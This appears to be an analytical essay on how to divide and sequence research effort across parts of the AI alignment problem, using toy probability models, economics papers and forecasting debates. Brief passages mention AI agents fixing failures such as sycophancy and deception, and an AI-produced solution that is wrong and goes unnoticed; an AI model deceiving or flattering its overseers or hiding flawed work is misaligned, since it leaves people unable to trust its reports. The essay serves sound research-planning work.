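In a disjunctive problem, the planner wants to minimize the chance that every route fails, which is the product of the routes' separate chances of failure. One more unit of effort on a route cuts its chance of failure by the proportion *f*/(1 − *F*), so the best division makes this ratio equal across the routes in use. For log-uniform difficulties the ratio is 1/(*x* ln(*b*/*x*)), which now depends on the upper limit *b* but not on the lower limit.

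If solving either A or B were enough, the best split of 10,000 researcher-years would be about 6,800 on A and 3,200 on B, for an 82% chance of success. Putting everything on A would give 75%. In the conjunctive problem, putting no effort into one part reduces the chance of success to zero.

When only one route has to succeed, it is sometimes best to drop the others. Suppose each route has a constant success rate, *f*/(1 − *F*), and that A takes 5,000 researcher-years on average and B takes 10,000. A's rate is then always twice B's, so all the effort should go to A. With 10,000 researcher-years, this gives an 86% chance of success, compared with 78% for an even split. If the problem needs both A and B, with the same two curves, the best split is about 4,500 to A and 5,500 to B, which gives a 25% chance of success.

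It therefore matters more to a funder whether a field needs just one workable approach or several together than exactly how difficult each one is. Backing only the most promising line is sensible if any one approach would be enough, but certain to fail if all of them are necessary.

### Where the conjunctive rule fails

Equalizing proportional gains across the parts is guaranteed to give the best split only if each part's success curve is log-concave, meaning that *f*/*F* keeps falling as effort grows. The log-uniform curve meets this condition once effort exceeds the part's minimum. Many S-shaped curves also meet it, and the rule can hold even while the problem as a whole is still below its turning point.

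Comparing small changes fails when a part can be solved either by a small trick or by a large programme, with nothing in between, so the planner has to compare whole plans. Suppose a trick that takes 10 researcher-years has a 20% chance of solving part B, and that B otherwise takes 6,000 in total. With 10 researcher-years on B and the other 9,990 on A, the chance of solving both is 15%. One more researcher-year on B achieves nothing, so a planner who compares only small changes would keep this split. Moving 5,990 researcher-years from A to B makes solving B certain and leaves A with a 65% chance, which more than quadruples the chance of solving both.

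The rule also doesn't help when the budget is smaller than the parts' minimum requirements combined, which is 110 researcher-years for A and B with their original curves. Every split then gives zero, so the effort is worthwhile only if somebody else will add to it.

### Joining a field that is already at work

Most funders decide where to add to other people's work. If others have put 9,000 researcher-years into A and 1,000 into B, the chance of solving both is 18.5%. One more researcher-year on B, the neglected part, raises that chance by about 0.008 percentage points, 27 times as much as the roughly 0.0003 points from one more on A.

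An additive problem would also favour the neglected part, but less strongly. If A and B had equal value on their own, logarithmic returns would make a researcher-year on B worth nine times one on A, because B has had a ninth of the effort. The remaining factor of three comes from the multiplication, since a gain on either part counts only if the other succeeds, and A is likely to succeed while B is not.

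A newcomer with 1,000 researcher-years would raise the overall chance to 24.0% by spending them on B and to 18.8% by spending them on A. Nothing more should go to A until B has received about 12,650 researcher-years. In practice, the main difficulty is identifying the necessary parts and how much work each has had. Funders can easily miss a part that has no name and no research community.

This advice is compatible with Kremer's prediction that the best workers will end up together instead of spreading out to help the weakest teams, because he is comparing many firms, each with its own product. If two firms have two tasks each, and two of the four workers succeed 90% of the time and the other two 50%, pairing like with like gives 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06 expected products, while mixing them gives 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90. Within any one firm, though, the gain from slightly better work on a task is the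 product of all the *other* workers' chances, which is largest for the weakest task. A planner with a single conjunctive problem is in the same position as one firm.

### Groups that wait for one another

No single planner controls alignment research, so separate groups may not divide the work as a planner would. In the two-part example, a group that can work only on B gains nothing by putting 5,000 researcher-years into it if nobody works on A, and the same is true in reverse. Each group's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so both can hold back even though both would gain if they went ahead together.

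Biagi and Denicolò (2014), in *Timing of Discovery and the Division of Profit With Complementary Innovations*, study this among specialised firms whose innovations are worth more in combination. Each firm has a reason to wait until the others have succeeded before it invests, which they call a war of attrition. To speed up innovation, the optimal policy rewards early innovators more than late ones, because the early ones risk that the remaining innovations never arrive. Applied to research funding, this would mean paying more for the first solved part than for the last.

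Kremer describes a related trap in education. When employers can't observe skill perfectly, workers can't be sure their coworkers will be equally skilled, so they train too little. Each worker also gains more from training when others train more, so an economy can get stuck at a low skill level or settle at a high one. A training subsidy has a multiplied effect because when it leads some workers to train, training becomes more worthwhile for others. By the same reasoning, a funder who credibly commits to one part of a conjunctive problem makes work on the other parts more valuable.

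Groups can also crowd onto the same part. Choi and Gerlach (2011), in *Selection Biases in Complementary R&D Projects*, give an example with two firms, two periods and two innovations that have value only together. An attempt at innovation A always succeeds, an attempt at B succeeds half the time, and each firm can make one attempt per period. If one firm starts on each, the chance of having both innovations by the end is 7/8. In equilibrium both firms start on A, and the chance is 3/4, because a firm that started on B alone would expect 11/32 of the product's value, while joining the other firm on A gives it 12/32. A patent on either innovation lets its holder demand half the value of the final product, so the patent's value does not depend on how hard the innovation was to achieve, as Choi and Gerlach note in their 2014 version.

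Patents play little part in alignment research, and many researchers want the whole problem solved regardless of who gets the credit. So these models don't show that alignment groups wait or crowd. But researchers need publishable results, and if solving an easy part brings as much recognition as solving a hard one, they have a milder version of the same incentive to choose the easy part.

### When AI labour is cheap for some parts only

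AI systems now do some alignment research, and they don't help equally with every part. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model as its teacher. Each method was scored by how much of the performance gap between the weak teacher and a fully trained strong model it recovered. Two human researchers reached 23% in seven days. The AI agents reached 97% after five more days, for about $18,000. The problem had one objective measure of success, and Anthropic calls it unusually well suited to automation. When Anthropic tried the agents' best method with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement.

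Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents ten known failures to fix, such as sycophancy and deception. Experienced human researchers had proposed methods for seven of these failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven. The comparison favours the agents, because they could test and revise their ideas and the humans could not. Running an agent cost about $4 an hour, against $150 for a human researcher. The agents' score was conjunctive because it was a geometric mean across several benchmarks for the same failure, so a method that left any one benchmark unimproved scored zero.

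Other parts of alignment have no such score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points to tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what test results imply about a model that nobody can safely test in the real situation. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue there that training on human approval leaves the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch. Researchers could then wrongly believe they had solved a part.

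Joe Carlsmith, in a 2025 essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, sorts research by how people check it. Some work aims to improve a measured score, and some is like normal science, where experiments can prove an interpretation wrong. Conceptual work, such as threat models and overall safety strategies, can be checked only by thinking and arguing about it, and people have a poor record of settling disagreements that way. He thinks empirical alignment research is broadly as hard to check as physics or biology. He worries more about conceptual research because it is harder to check, though he says it isn't yet clear that it will be much harder to automate in practice.

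Suppose 10,000 researcher-years of human effort are to be divided between A, the parts that AI can do, and B, the parts that need human judgement. If AI makes each researcher ten times as productive on A and no more productive on B, the best split moves from 4,050 years on A and 5,950 on B to 3,400 and 6,600, and the chance of solving both rises from 28.9% to 40%. If AI labour becomes so abundant that A is sure to be solved without people, all the human effort should go to B, and the chance reaches 50%, which more AI labour on A can't raise. Even 50% is optimistic if the people who were best at A are poorly suited to B.

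Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, reach a similar conclusion for ordinary jobs. When a job's output is the product of the quality of each task, automating some tasks lets workers concentrate on the rest and makes the remaining bottlenecks more valuable. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models AI development as many tasks that only partly substitute for one another. If AI labour is plentiful but can do only some of the tasks, people do only the others, and total output has a ceiling. With the degree of substitution Tadepalli uses, any amount of AI that can do half the tasks raises output at most about sixfold.

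Suppose AI looks certain to solve A, but there is a one in five chance that its solution is wrong and nobody notices. The overall chance of success then falls from 50% to 40%, and checking the AI's work becomes another necessary part that competes with B for human effort. Anthropic expects something similar, with the main bottleneck moving from proposing ideas to evaluating results.

Carlsmith gives a reason not to leave A to AIs too quickly. He argues that automated empirical research can help to automate conceptual research, for example by testing ways for people to judge work they could not evaluate alone, or by improving tools for looking inside models. In the illustration, making researchers ten times as productive on B alone raises the chance of solving both parts to 46%, more than the same improvement on A alone. Work on A that speeds up B could therefore be worth more than its direct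 effect on A. Carlsmith also tentatively thinks that building AIs able to do alignment research safely at the level of top experts won't require major conceptual advances that experiments can't test. If he is right, most of the conceptual work is needed later, when far more labour will be available. He treats shortages of data, time and investment as serious risks in their own right.

### Parts that decision-makers can see

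Work on a necessary part never does harm in these calculations, but Wei Dai (2025) argues in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* that it can. Company leaders and policymakers understand legible safety problems and are unlikely to release a system until these are solved. Illegible problems are so obscure that leaders may release a system without noticing that they are unsolved. Solving the legible problems therefore brings the release forward and leaves less time for the illegible ones.

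Suppose leaders will release a powerful system as soon as researchers solve the visible part of the problem, which will take ten years at the present pace. Another 100 people are working on a hidden part whose difficulty lies between 10 and 100,000 researcher-years. By the release they will have done 1,000 researcher-years of work, which gives them a 50% chance of solving it. If a funder pays to have the visible part solved in five years instead, the hidden part gets only 500 researcher-years, and the chance of solving it falls to 42.5%. Speeding up the visible part therefore makes overall success less likely, even though both parts are necessary.

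Funders and researchers tend to overlook what leaders overlook, so Dai expects the illegible problems to be neglected as well. He concludes that the best work is making illegible problems legible, which he rates as almost as good as solving them. *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, a follow-up, lists some of his own candidates, including the need for AI systems that help with safety research to be good at philosophy. Automation may add to his worry, since the failures that agents can fix easily are mostly those with public benchmarks, which are also among the easiest for a company's leaders to see.

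The argument depends on leaders waiting. One commenter doubted that they do, noting that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself MechaHitler. If the release date is fixed whatever researchers achieve, faster work on the visible part does no harm, and the rule of equal proportional gains applies again. Another commenter objected that legibility comes in degrees, and that working on a half-understood problem is a good way to help others understand it.

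Dai restates a counterargument from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that legible problems, such as aligning current models, may be prerequisites for less legible ones, such as aligning much more capable models. Work on the first would then build knowledge and skills for the second. Dai replies that there may be even less legible problems, which would be safer and more valuable to work on. If Christiano is right, cutting effort on the visible part would also slow the hidden part, and the five years gained in the illustration would be worth less than they appear.

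## Which part to work on first, and moving effort as parts are solved

Dividing the budget permanently in advance wastes effort whenever a part needs less than it was given. If one part gets 5,000 researcher-years and needs only 200, the remaining 4,800 achieve nothing, even if they would have been enough to solve the other part. Most research directors can reduce this waste by moving people to another part once they have solved the first.

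### When the difficulties have to fit one budget

Suppose researchers work on one part until they solve it and then put everything into the next. The effort they need is the sum of the parts' difficulties, and they succeed if that sum fits the budget. For two independent parts, each log-uniform between *a* and *b*, and a budget *X* well above *a* but no higher than *b*, the chance of success is approximately

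*P*(*X*) ≈ (ln²(*X*/*a*) − π²/6) / ln²(*b*/*a*)

Without the π²/6, this would be the chance that each part on its own fits within the whole budget. Subtracting π²/6 removes the cases where each part fits alone but the two together don't. In the illustration, with a budget of 10,000 researcher-years, the chance that both parts fit is about 54%, compared with 46% for a fixed even split. A fixed even split would need about 17,700 researcher-years to reach 54%.

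The advantage of moving effort as parts are solved grows with the number of parts, because each extra part is another whose fixed share can turn out too large or too small. These are the chances of solving every part with the same 10,000 researcher-years.

| Number of parts | Fixed even split | Effort moves on after each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46% | 54% |
| 3 | 25% | 38% |
| 5 | 6% | 17% |

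Moving effort as parts are solved raises the success curve but hardly changes where returns begin to diminish. With two parts, returns begin to diminish at 46 researcher-years and a 1.3% chance of success if effort moves, compared with 54 researcher-years and 1.2% if it doesn't. Real research fields probably fall between the two columns, since an expert on one part may need years to become useful on another.

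With a fixed budget and no other use for it, the order of work makes no difference to these chances. If one part needs 2,000 researcher-years and the other 7,000, the total is 9,000 whichever comes first. The total is the same if researchers switch back and forth, provided they can resume each part where they left off. A planner who knew both difficulties from the start would still succeed only 54% of the time. The only advantage would be recognizing the other 46% of cases in advance and spending the money on something else.

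### Trying first the part most likely to fail for its cost

Order begins to matter when researchers can recognise that a part has failed and save the effort they would have spent on the rest. In the simplest version, each part gets a single attempt. An attempt on part A costs *c*ᴬ and succeeds with probability *p*ᴬ, an attempt on part B costs *c*ᴮ and succeeds with probability *p*ᴮ, and the planner stops after any failure. The chance of solving both is *p*ᴬ × *p*ᴮ in either order, but the expected costs differ:

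A first: *c*ᴬ + *p*ᴬ*c*ᴮ

B first: *c*ᴮ + *p*ᴮ*c*ᴬ

Starting with A is cheaper when

(1 − *p*ᴬ)/*c*ᴬ > (1 − *p*ᴮ)/*c*ᴮ

so the planner should begin with the part that has the highest probability of failure per unit of cost. The same comparison settles longer lists. Swapping two neighbouring parts doesn't change the expected cost of anything before or after them, so any list that breaks the rule somewhere becomes cheaper after a swap there.

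Suppose one part takes 1,000 researcher-years and has a 20% chance of failing, and another takes 2,000 and has a 60% chance. The larger part has a higher chance of failing per researcher-year. If work stops when a part fails, starting with the larger part takes 2,400 researcher-years on average, compared with 2,600 in the other order. The chance of solving both is 32% in either order.

*Time-critical testing and search problems* (2021) reports that three researchers found this rule independently in the 1960s, each in a different context. For example, it gives the cheapest order for inspecting a system that runs only if every component works. For a system that needs just one working component, *Sequential testing problem* (2025), a review of that literature, recommends starting instead with the highest probability of success per unit of cost. A funder should therefore begin with the cheap,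 doubtful parts if every part is needed, and with the cheap, promising ones if any workable route is enough.

Parts of a research programme often have some value of their own, and this can change the order. Agastya and Birulin (2021), in *Optimal Scheduling under Adverse Selection & Hidden Actions*, study projects such as drug development, in which specialists carry out risky tasks and completing all of them brings a large extra benefit. If a task succeeds with probability *p*, costs *c* and is worth *r* by itself, they rank it by

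(*p* × *r* − *c*) / (1 − *p*)

and start with the highest value. When *r* is zero, this is the same as the rule above. Tasks whose own expected benefit covers their cost are worth doing whatever happens to the rest.

For example, suppose two tasks cost 100 each. One has a 50% chance of success and no value on its own, so it scores −200. The other has an 80% chance of success and is worth 100 on its own, so it scores −100 and should go first, even though it is less likely to fail. Similarly, an alignment technique that makes today's chatbots more useful may offset part of its cost, which is a reason to work on it early even if it is unlikely to be the part that fails.

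Agastya and Birulin also let specialists keep their costs and effort secret. The ranking still holds, except that the project's owner has to treat each specialist as somewhat more expensive than they really are. They admit that assuming tasks can be done in any order is extreme. American drug regulators require basic research, pre-clinical work, clinical trials and review in that sequence, and only tasks within and between those stages can be reordered.

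A part may also allow more than one attempt. In *Project scheduling with modular project completion on a bottleneck resource*, Coolen, Wei and colleagues consider projects in which every module must succeed but a module can contain several alternative attempts. They show that it is best to abandon the project only when some module has run out of attempts or the remaining attempts are no longer worth their cost, and never immediately after a success. A success removes one obstacle without changing the final payoff, so it can't be a reason to stop.

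### Steinhardt's two ways of ranking tasks

Many researchers start with the parts they know how to do. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt writes in *Research as a stochastic decision process* (2018) that he used to do this. He would finish the easy parts of a project, meet a fundamental obstacle in the hard part, and have to scrap the whole plan. He recommends ordering tasks by how informative they are per unit of time, and gives two ways to measure this.

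In his example, an easy task takes 30 minutes and has a 90% chance of success, and a hard one takes 4 hours and has a 40% chance. Measured by expected time saved, the easy task should go first. It has a 10% chance of failing, which would save the 240 minutes needed for the hard task, so starting with it saves 24 minutes on average. Starting with the hard task has a 60% chance of saving 30 minutes, or 18 on average.

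His other measure is the rate at which failures appear. If a task of length *T* succeeds with probability *p*, and failure is equally likely to appear at every moment, the rate is −ln(*p*)/*T*. This gives 0.0035 per minute for the easy task and 0.0038 for the hard one, so by this measure the hard task should go first.

The two answers differ because they assume different things about when a researcher discovers a failure. The time-saved calculation assumes that someone on a doomed task finds out only at the end. With a constant failure rate, the researcher often finds out earlier, which shortens a long, risky task far more than a short, safe one. The hard task then takes about 157 minutes on average instead of 240, and the easy one about 28 instead of 30. Dividing each task's probability of failure by this average time gives Steinhardt's failure rates. So both calculations use the same rule,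 which divides a task's probability of failure by the time a researcher expects to spend on it before stopping.

The order hardly matters in this example. Easy-first saves 6 minutes out of about 250 under one assumption, and hard-first saves less than 2 minutes out of 170 under the other. The order matters much more when the tasks differ clearly. Steinhardt also compares a 12-hour calculation that has a 90% chance of working with an unfamiliar 2-hour task that has a 65% chance. Starting with the unfamiliar task takes 9.8 hours on average, compared with 13.8 for starting with the calculation.

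He thinks researchers gain even more by looking for easily obtained evidence about every task before carrying any of them out. For example, someone who plans to build a large dataset and train a model on it can first download a few thousand examples and check whether they are suitable. Suppose a part of a research programme would take 1,000 researcher-years and has a 50% chance of failing, and a pilot study taking 50 researcher-years would expose half of those failures. Per researcher-year, the pilot is ten times as likely as the full attempt to reveal a failure, so it should come well before the full attempt and probably before work on the other parts.

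### When the evidence builds up gradually

Each year that a large research problem remains unsolved makes it a little more likely that the problem is very hard, but there is seldom a definite moment when the work fails. In the two-part illustration, there is a 50% chance that 1,000 researcher-years solve part A. If they do, the chance of finishing both parts within 10,000 researcher-years rises from 54% to about 75%. If they don't, it falls to 34%, even though nobody has worked on part B.

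A part may also be impossible, so a planner needs to know when to stop. *Experimentation in organizations* (Moroni, 2022) models a project with two tasks that must both be solved, in a fixed order, and either may be infeasible. Each unit of effort on a feasible task has the same chance of solving it. As effort fails, the estimated probability that the task is feasible falls. It is efficient to stop when that probability times the value of solving the task no longer exceeds the cost of another unit of effort.

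Solving the first task is valuable only because it allows work on the second. Suppose each task has an 80% chance of being feasible. One unit of effort is the average amount that a feasible task needs, and the finished project is worth five units. The second task is then worth working on until the chance that it is feasible drops to 20%, which happens after 2.8 units of effort without success. The first task is worth working on only until that chance drops to 41%, after 1.8 units. At that point, the chance that the whole project is feasible has fallen from 64% to 33%.

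How long to keep working on a part therefore depends on how much uncertain work would remain after solving it. A team that has solved every other part should keep trying much longer on the last one than it would have at the start. Moroni also finds that a manager who can't observe effort stops sooner than is efficient, because people who expect the work to last a long time are tempted to put off effort and cost more to motivate.

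These stopping rules work only as well as people can judge failure, and some evidence suggests that good ideas get dropped. In *Learning When to Quit*, Ganglmair, Simcoe and Tarantino (2018) studied proposals to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet. They estimate that 60% of the proposals were good enough to publish, but that only a third of these survived review. Conjunctive problems are especially exposed to this mistake. If five parts are all solvable, and each faces one review with a 10% chance of wrongly calling it hopeless, the project survives all five reviews only 59% of the time.

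### Work that more people cannot speed up

All these calculations count one person working for ten years the same as ten people working for one. Working on parts one at a time saves effort when something fails, and Biagi and Denicolò identify cases where it is best to pursue complementary innovations in a set order even though each could be achieved independently. But working in sequence takes longer, and alignment research may run out of time before it runs out of money.

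Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described a toy model in which alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 come in five-year chunks that can be done in parallel, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 come in four chunks that take 25 years each, however many people work on them. If powerful AI is 26 years away, bringing it forward by two years is fatal in this model, even if the world gets all 900 parallel person-years in exchange.

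The roughly 600 researchers McAleese counted do that much work in under two years, but in Soares's model they would still need 25 years to finish. Forty people could finish in the same time, with four on the long chunks and 36 on the rest, and adding more people would not bring the finishing date forward.

The order of work also changes, because the long chunks have to start immediately, even if they are the most likely to succeed. Starting them a year later delays the finish by a year. The parallel work could start as late as year 21 and still be finished by a deadline in year 26, if 180 people were available then.

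All four long chunks have to finish before the deadline, so if their lengths are uncertain, the chances multiply as they do with a fixed division of effort. If the chunks are independent and each has an 80% chance of being ready in time, there is a 41% chance that all four will be. Moving people from a finished chunk to an unfinished one doesn't help, so a flexible budget loses its advantage.

Soares believes the real problem resembles his model. He expects close observation of existing systems to divide well among many people, but theoretical work to divide badly, because someone needs the right concepts before anything else can proceed. He compares theoretical work with general relativity, which he thinks required someone to spend years rethinking the basic ideas, and with fields that advanced only after a new generation had grown up with the old framework and seen past it. If alignment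 needs three such rounds, five years of intense work by a huge field just before powerful AI arrives won't be enough.

Soares's imaginary opponent replies that far more talented people will work on alignment once there is a dangerous system to study. That is a good answer only for work that can be done in parallel. The main uncertainty is how much of the work must be done serially, and Soares's evidence on this is mostly his reading of the history of mathematics and physics, with figures he invented for the argument.

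AI labour makes this harder to judge. If the long chunks consist of thinking, and AI systems can do a year of a person's thinking in a month, 25 serial years shrink to about two. If the chunks require waiting for experiments, or for people to understand and trust a new idea, the saving is much smaller.

### What abandoning alignment would mean

When a drug turns out to be toxic, its developer stops the trials and loses only what it has spent. A charity that loses faith in alignment can similarly fund something else, so the ordering rule applies to it unchanged. For humanity as a whole, ending alignment research saves some salaries but leaves the danger in place if AI developers keep building more powerful systems. The practical alternatives are to delay those systems or change the plan for making them safe.

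Both of these take time to arrange, so the main benefit of discovering a failure early is the warning. The same ordering rule gives the earliest warning on average if the planner applies it to the calendar time each part takes to test. Suppose one necessary part of a safety plan takes four years to test and has a 20% chance of failing, while another takes one year and has a 50% chance of failing. If the plan is going to fail, starting with the one-year part reveals this after 1.7 years on average, compared with 4.7 years when starting with the four-year part. With enough people, the planner can test both at once and learn still sooner.

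A delay helps more after early work has failed than at the outset. In the two-part illustration, doubling the budget from 10,000 to 20,000 researcher-years at the outset raises the chance of success from 54% to 66%. After 1,000 unsuccessful researcher-years on part A, the same extension raises it from 34% to 50%. The gain is larger because the failure rules out the easier possibilities, leaving harder ones where the extra effort matters more. A delay without any alignment research would not help, except by giving any slow serial work more time.

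Changing the plan means dropping an approach to a part while still trying to solve that part. In *When to Abandon a Research Project and Search for a New One* (McCardle, Tsetlin and Winkler, 2018), the downside of persisting with a project is that it delays the next one. Their summary for managers reduces the decision to how quickly a firm finds new projects and how quickly it usually completes them. The faster it can find new projects, the less time it should spend on an unresolved one. By the same reasoning, alignment researchers with few other ideas for a necessary part should stay with a disappointing approach longer than those with many.

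An approach may disappoint because it is bad, or because the problem is hard. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu 2026) derives the best policy for a solver who can't tell which. If the difficulty were known, the solver would never return to an abandoned approach. When it is unknown, each failure is also evidence that the whole problem is hard, and on a hard problem a short trial is weak evidence about whether an approach works. The best policy therefore alternates between trying new approaches and returning to old ones, with more and more effort going to the existing approaches before each new one is tried. This is a reason for a field to keep records of abandoned approaches and to retain some people who know how to use them.

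Warning AI developers early helps only if they would act on it. If they would release their systems on the same date whatever researchers found, discovering a failure in the first year rather than the last would help only by giving researchers more time to try another approach.

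## When the parts are not independent

Independence is a strong assumption for alignment because its parts all concern the same AI systems. If those systems' internals turn out to be easy to understand, for example, several parts may become easier together.

### Easy worlds and hard worlds

Suppose alignment has five parts and the world is equally likely to be easy or hard. Researchers have a 90% chance of solving each part in an easy world and a 10% chance in a hard one. A planner who doesn't know which world this is gives each part a 50% chance, and multiplying five of those gives 3%. But the chance of solving all five is about 30%, the average of 59% (0.9⁵) in an easy world and almost zero in a hard one.

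Multiplying the probabilities still works if each one is conditional on solving the earlier parts. The first part has a 50% chance. If it is solved, the world is 90% likely to be easy, which raises the second part's chance to 82%. The third part's chance is then 89%, and the last two have about 90% each. These five numbers multiply to 30%.

Adding parts also lowers the chance of solving all of them proportionally less. Going from five parts to ten lowers it from 30% to 17%, whereas with independent parts, each with a 50% chance of being solved, it would fall from 3% to 0.1%.

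The link between the parts changes which work is worth doing. Raising each part's chance in the easy world from 90% to 95% adds nine percentage points to the chance of solving everything. Raising it in the hard world from 10% to 50% adds less than two, even though the increase for each part is much larger. A planner who needs all five parts should therefore plan mostly for the easy world, even though it is no more likely than the hard one.

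### One difficulty for every part

In the extreme case, the parts have exactly the same unknown difficulty. If each part's difficulty lies between 10 and 100,000 researcher-years, and whatever the figure is, it is the same for all *n* parts, then an even split solves them all at the same moment. The chance of success is

*P*(*X*) = ln(*X*/(*na*)) / ln(*b*/*a*)

This is the curve for a single problem, shifted to the right so that reaching any given chance of success takes *n* times as much effort. With 10,000 researcher-years, five such parts have a 58% chance of success, compared with 75% for a single problem and 6% for five independent parts. The chance of success is zero for the first 50 researcher-years, because each of the five parts takes at least 10. After that, returns are logarithmic, as they are for a single problem, without the increasing returns that independent parts produce.

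When all the parts share one difficulty, each needs the same amount of effort, so moving people from solved parts to unsolved ones doesn't help. With five independent parts, it raises the chance of solving them all from 6% to 17%. Neglecting a part does more harm when the difficulty is shared, because success depends only on the part that gets the least effort. If two such parts receive 9,000 and 1,000 researcher-years, the chance of solving both is 50%, the same as if each had received 1,000.

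Most real cases probably lie between fully independent parts and parts that all share a single difficulty. Suppose the difficulties follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a median of 1,000 researcher-years. If every part receives 1,000 researcher-years, each has a 50% chance of being solved. These are the chances of solving all the parts.

| Number of parts | Independent parts | Half the variation has a common cause | One difficulty for all |
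|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 33% | 50% |
| 5 | 3% | 17% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9% | 50% |

Each entry in the middle column is exactly 1/(*n* + 1). When half the variation has a common cause, researchers solve a part if the good luck shared by all the parts outweighs that part's own bad luck. They solve every part only if the shared draw is the largest of *n* + 1 similar draws, which happens one time in *n* + 1. For five parts, returns per researcher-year then start to diminish when the chance of success reaches 1.4%, compared with 5.5% when the parts are independent.

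Planners won't usually know how strongly the parts are linked, and even a small chance that they share one difficulty can make returns diminish. In the earlier example of five parts with the box from 10 to 100,000, a 5% chance of a single shared difficulty and a 95% chance of independence make returns per researcher-year diminish all the way from the 50th researcher-year to certain success. With ten parts, the chance of a single difficulty has to be about a quarter for this to happen. At low levels of effort, independent parts have almost no chance of all succeeding, so nearly all the benefit of extra work comes from the possibility that the parts are linked. Planners should therefore expect increasing returns from five wide-open parts only if they are very confident that the parts are independent.

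### How finely to cut a problem

The number of parts depends partly on who writes the list. Someone who gives alignment a 50% chance of success at some level of effort, then divides it into five independent parts, has to give each part about 87% to stay consistent. With ten parts, the figure is 93%. But people who feel ignorant about a part usually give it 50%, or draw the same wide box for it that they would have drawn for the whole, so the problem looks harder as the list gets longer.

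In the illustration, a box over the whole problem gives a 50% chance of success at 1,000 researcher-years. The same box over each of five independent parts, with 200 researcher-years each, gives 0.4%. Over ten parts with 100 researcher-years each, it gives about one chance in a million. The probability falls only because the planner has divided the problem into more parts, without learning anything new about AI.

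Each part of a problem should take less work than the whole. If the whole takes between 10 and 100,000 researcher-years and splits into five equal parts, each part takes between 2 and 20,000, and the parts are hard or easy together because they are shares of one total. Splitting effort evenly among them then gives the same chance of success as for the undivided problem at every level of total effort. Giving each part the full range of 10 to 100,000 instead makes the whole problem five times as large, which lowers the chance of success with 1,000 researcher-years from 50% to 33%. Also treating the parts as independent lowers it to 0.4%.

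Planners can catch this by estimating the chance for the whole directly and comparing it with the product of the parts. A mismatch shows that at least one estimate is wrong, but it doesn't show which, and the wrong one could be the estimate for the whole.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky warns against nearly all reasoning of this kind. His main example is a forecast from August 2015 by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four stages and prediction markets gave him a 74% chance of the nomination, compared with the 25% implied by a 50% chance at each of the two remaining stages.

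Yudkowsky accepts that a low estimate at the outset may have been reasonable, but he objects mainly to the later 50% figures. If Trump passed the first four stages, he must have been a stronger candidate than Silver supposed, so his chances at the last two should have been something like 90% and 80%. Even people who know they should multiply conditional probabilities tend to get this wrong, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than living through one. In the example of easy and hard worlds, a forecaster who moves only halfway from 50% to the correct conditional figures gets 11% instead of 30%.

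He adds that forecasters often forget other routes to the same outcome and tend to choose middling probabilities, so a long enough list of conditions can push the estimated chance of any outcome towards zero. Anyone who wants a low estimate will therefore be tempted to add conditions.

The piece also criticized an estimate of whether cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. The blogger who made the estimate, jefftk (2016), replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that his probabilities were already conditional. For instance, he had thought it unlikely that running a simulation of him would be too expensive, because a world where the earlier steps had succeeded would have very cheap computers. He agreed that it is difficult to fully imagine a run of successes, and that his first version had so many "other" categories that they alone gave a 75% chance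 of failure. He had corrected this problem of cutting too finely in a later version.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's piece thought the conditional estimates were probably still off. The cryonics estimate implied only about a 3% chance that freezing a person and keeping them frozen would go well. If it did go well, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become large and successful, in which case most of the later steps would also be more likely to work. Listing thirty steps and adjusting the probability of each for every such explanation is daunting.

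But some outcomes require every step, and jefftk notes that businesses routinely estimate how many visitors will become customers by multiplying the rates at each step. He thinks this works much better than guessing the final figure. A participant in the Good Judgement Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its best forecasters used the method all the time.

Estimating the probability of the whole directly also introduces bias. In *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events*, Bar-Hillel (1973) let people bet either on drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red, or on drawing red seven times in a row, with replacement, from a bag that was 90% red. Most preferred the seven draws, though the chance of winning that bet was 48%. People overestimate the probability of a conjunction when each step looks safe, and underestimate it when they cautiously assign 50% to every step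 on a long list.

The warning is good advice about which probabilities to multiply, but it leaves open whether alignment is conjunctive. A planner with several necessary parts should ask how likely a given effort is to solve the second part if researchers have already solved the first. If that probability is the same as it would be without assuming the first part is solved, the parts are independent. If it is much higher, the long flat start of the success curve mostly disappears.

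### A bad idea or a hard problem

Failure on one part is also evidence about the others, though it is harder to interpret. In the example of easy and hard worlds, a failed attempt on the first part makes it 90% likely that the world is hard and lowers the second part's chance of success from 50% to 18%. This assumes that the attempt was a fair test of the part's difficulty, but researchers often fail because they picked the wrong approach.

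In Wu's model, each approach to a problem is either valid or flawed, and only a valid one can succeed. The problem itself is either easy or hard, which determines how quickly a valid approach works, and this difficulty is the same for all approaches. The solver can't tell a flawed approach from a hard problem.

Suppose half of all approaches are flawed and never succeed, and the 90% and 10% chances apply only to sound ones. One failure then makes it 63% likely that the world is hard, instead of 90%, and the chance that a sound approach solves the second part falls only from 50% to 39%. A success still raises that chance to 82%, because only sound approaches succeed. An early solution to one part should therefore raise confidence in the other parts more than an early failure lowers it.

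In one of Wu's numerical examples, a solver spends 1.06 units of time on a first approach and then the same on a second. As the second approach fails, the solver becomes *more* confident that the first was valid, because a hard problem would explain both failures. This is partly why the best policy returns to abandoned approaches.

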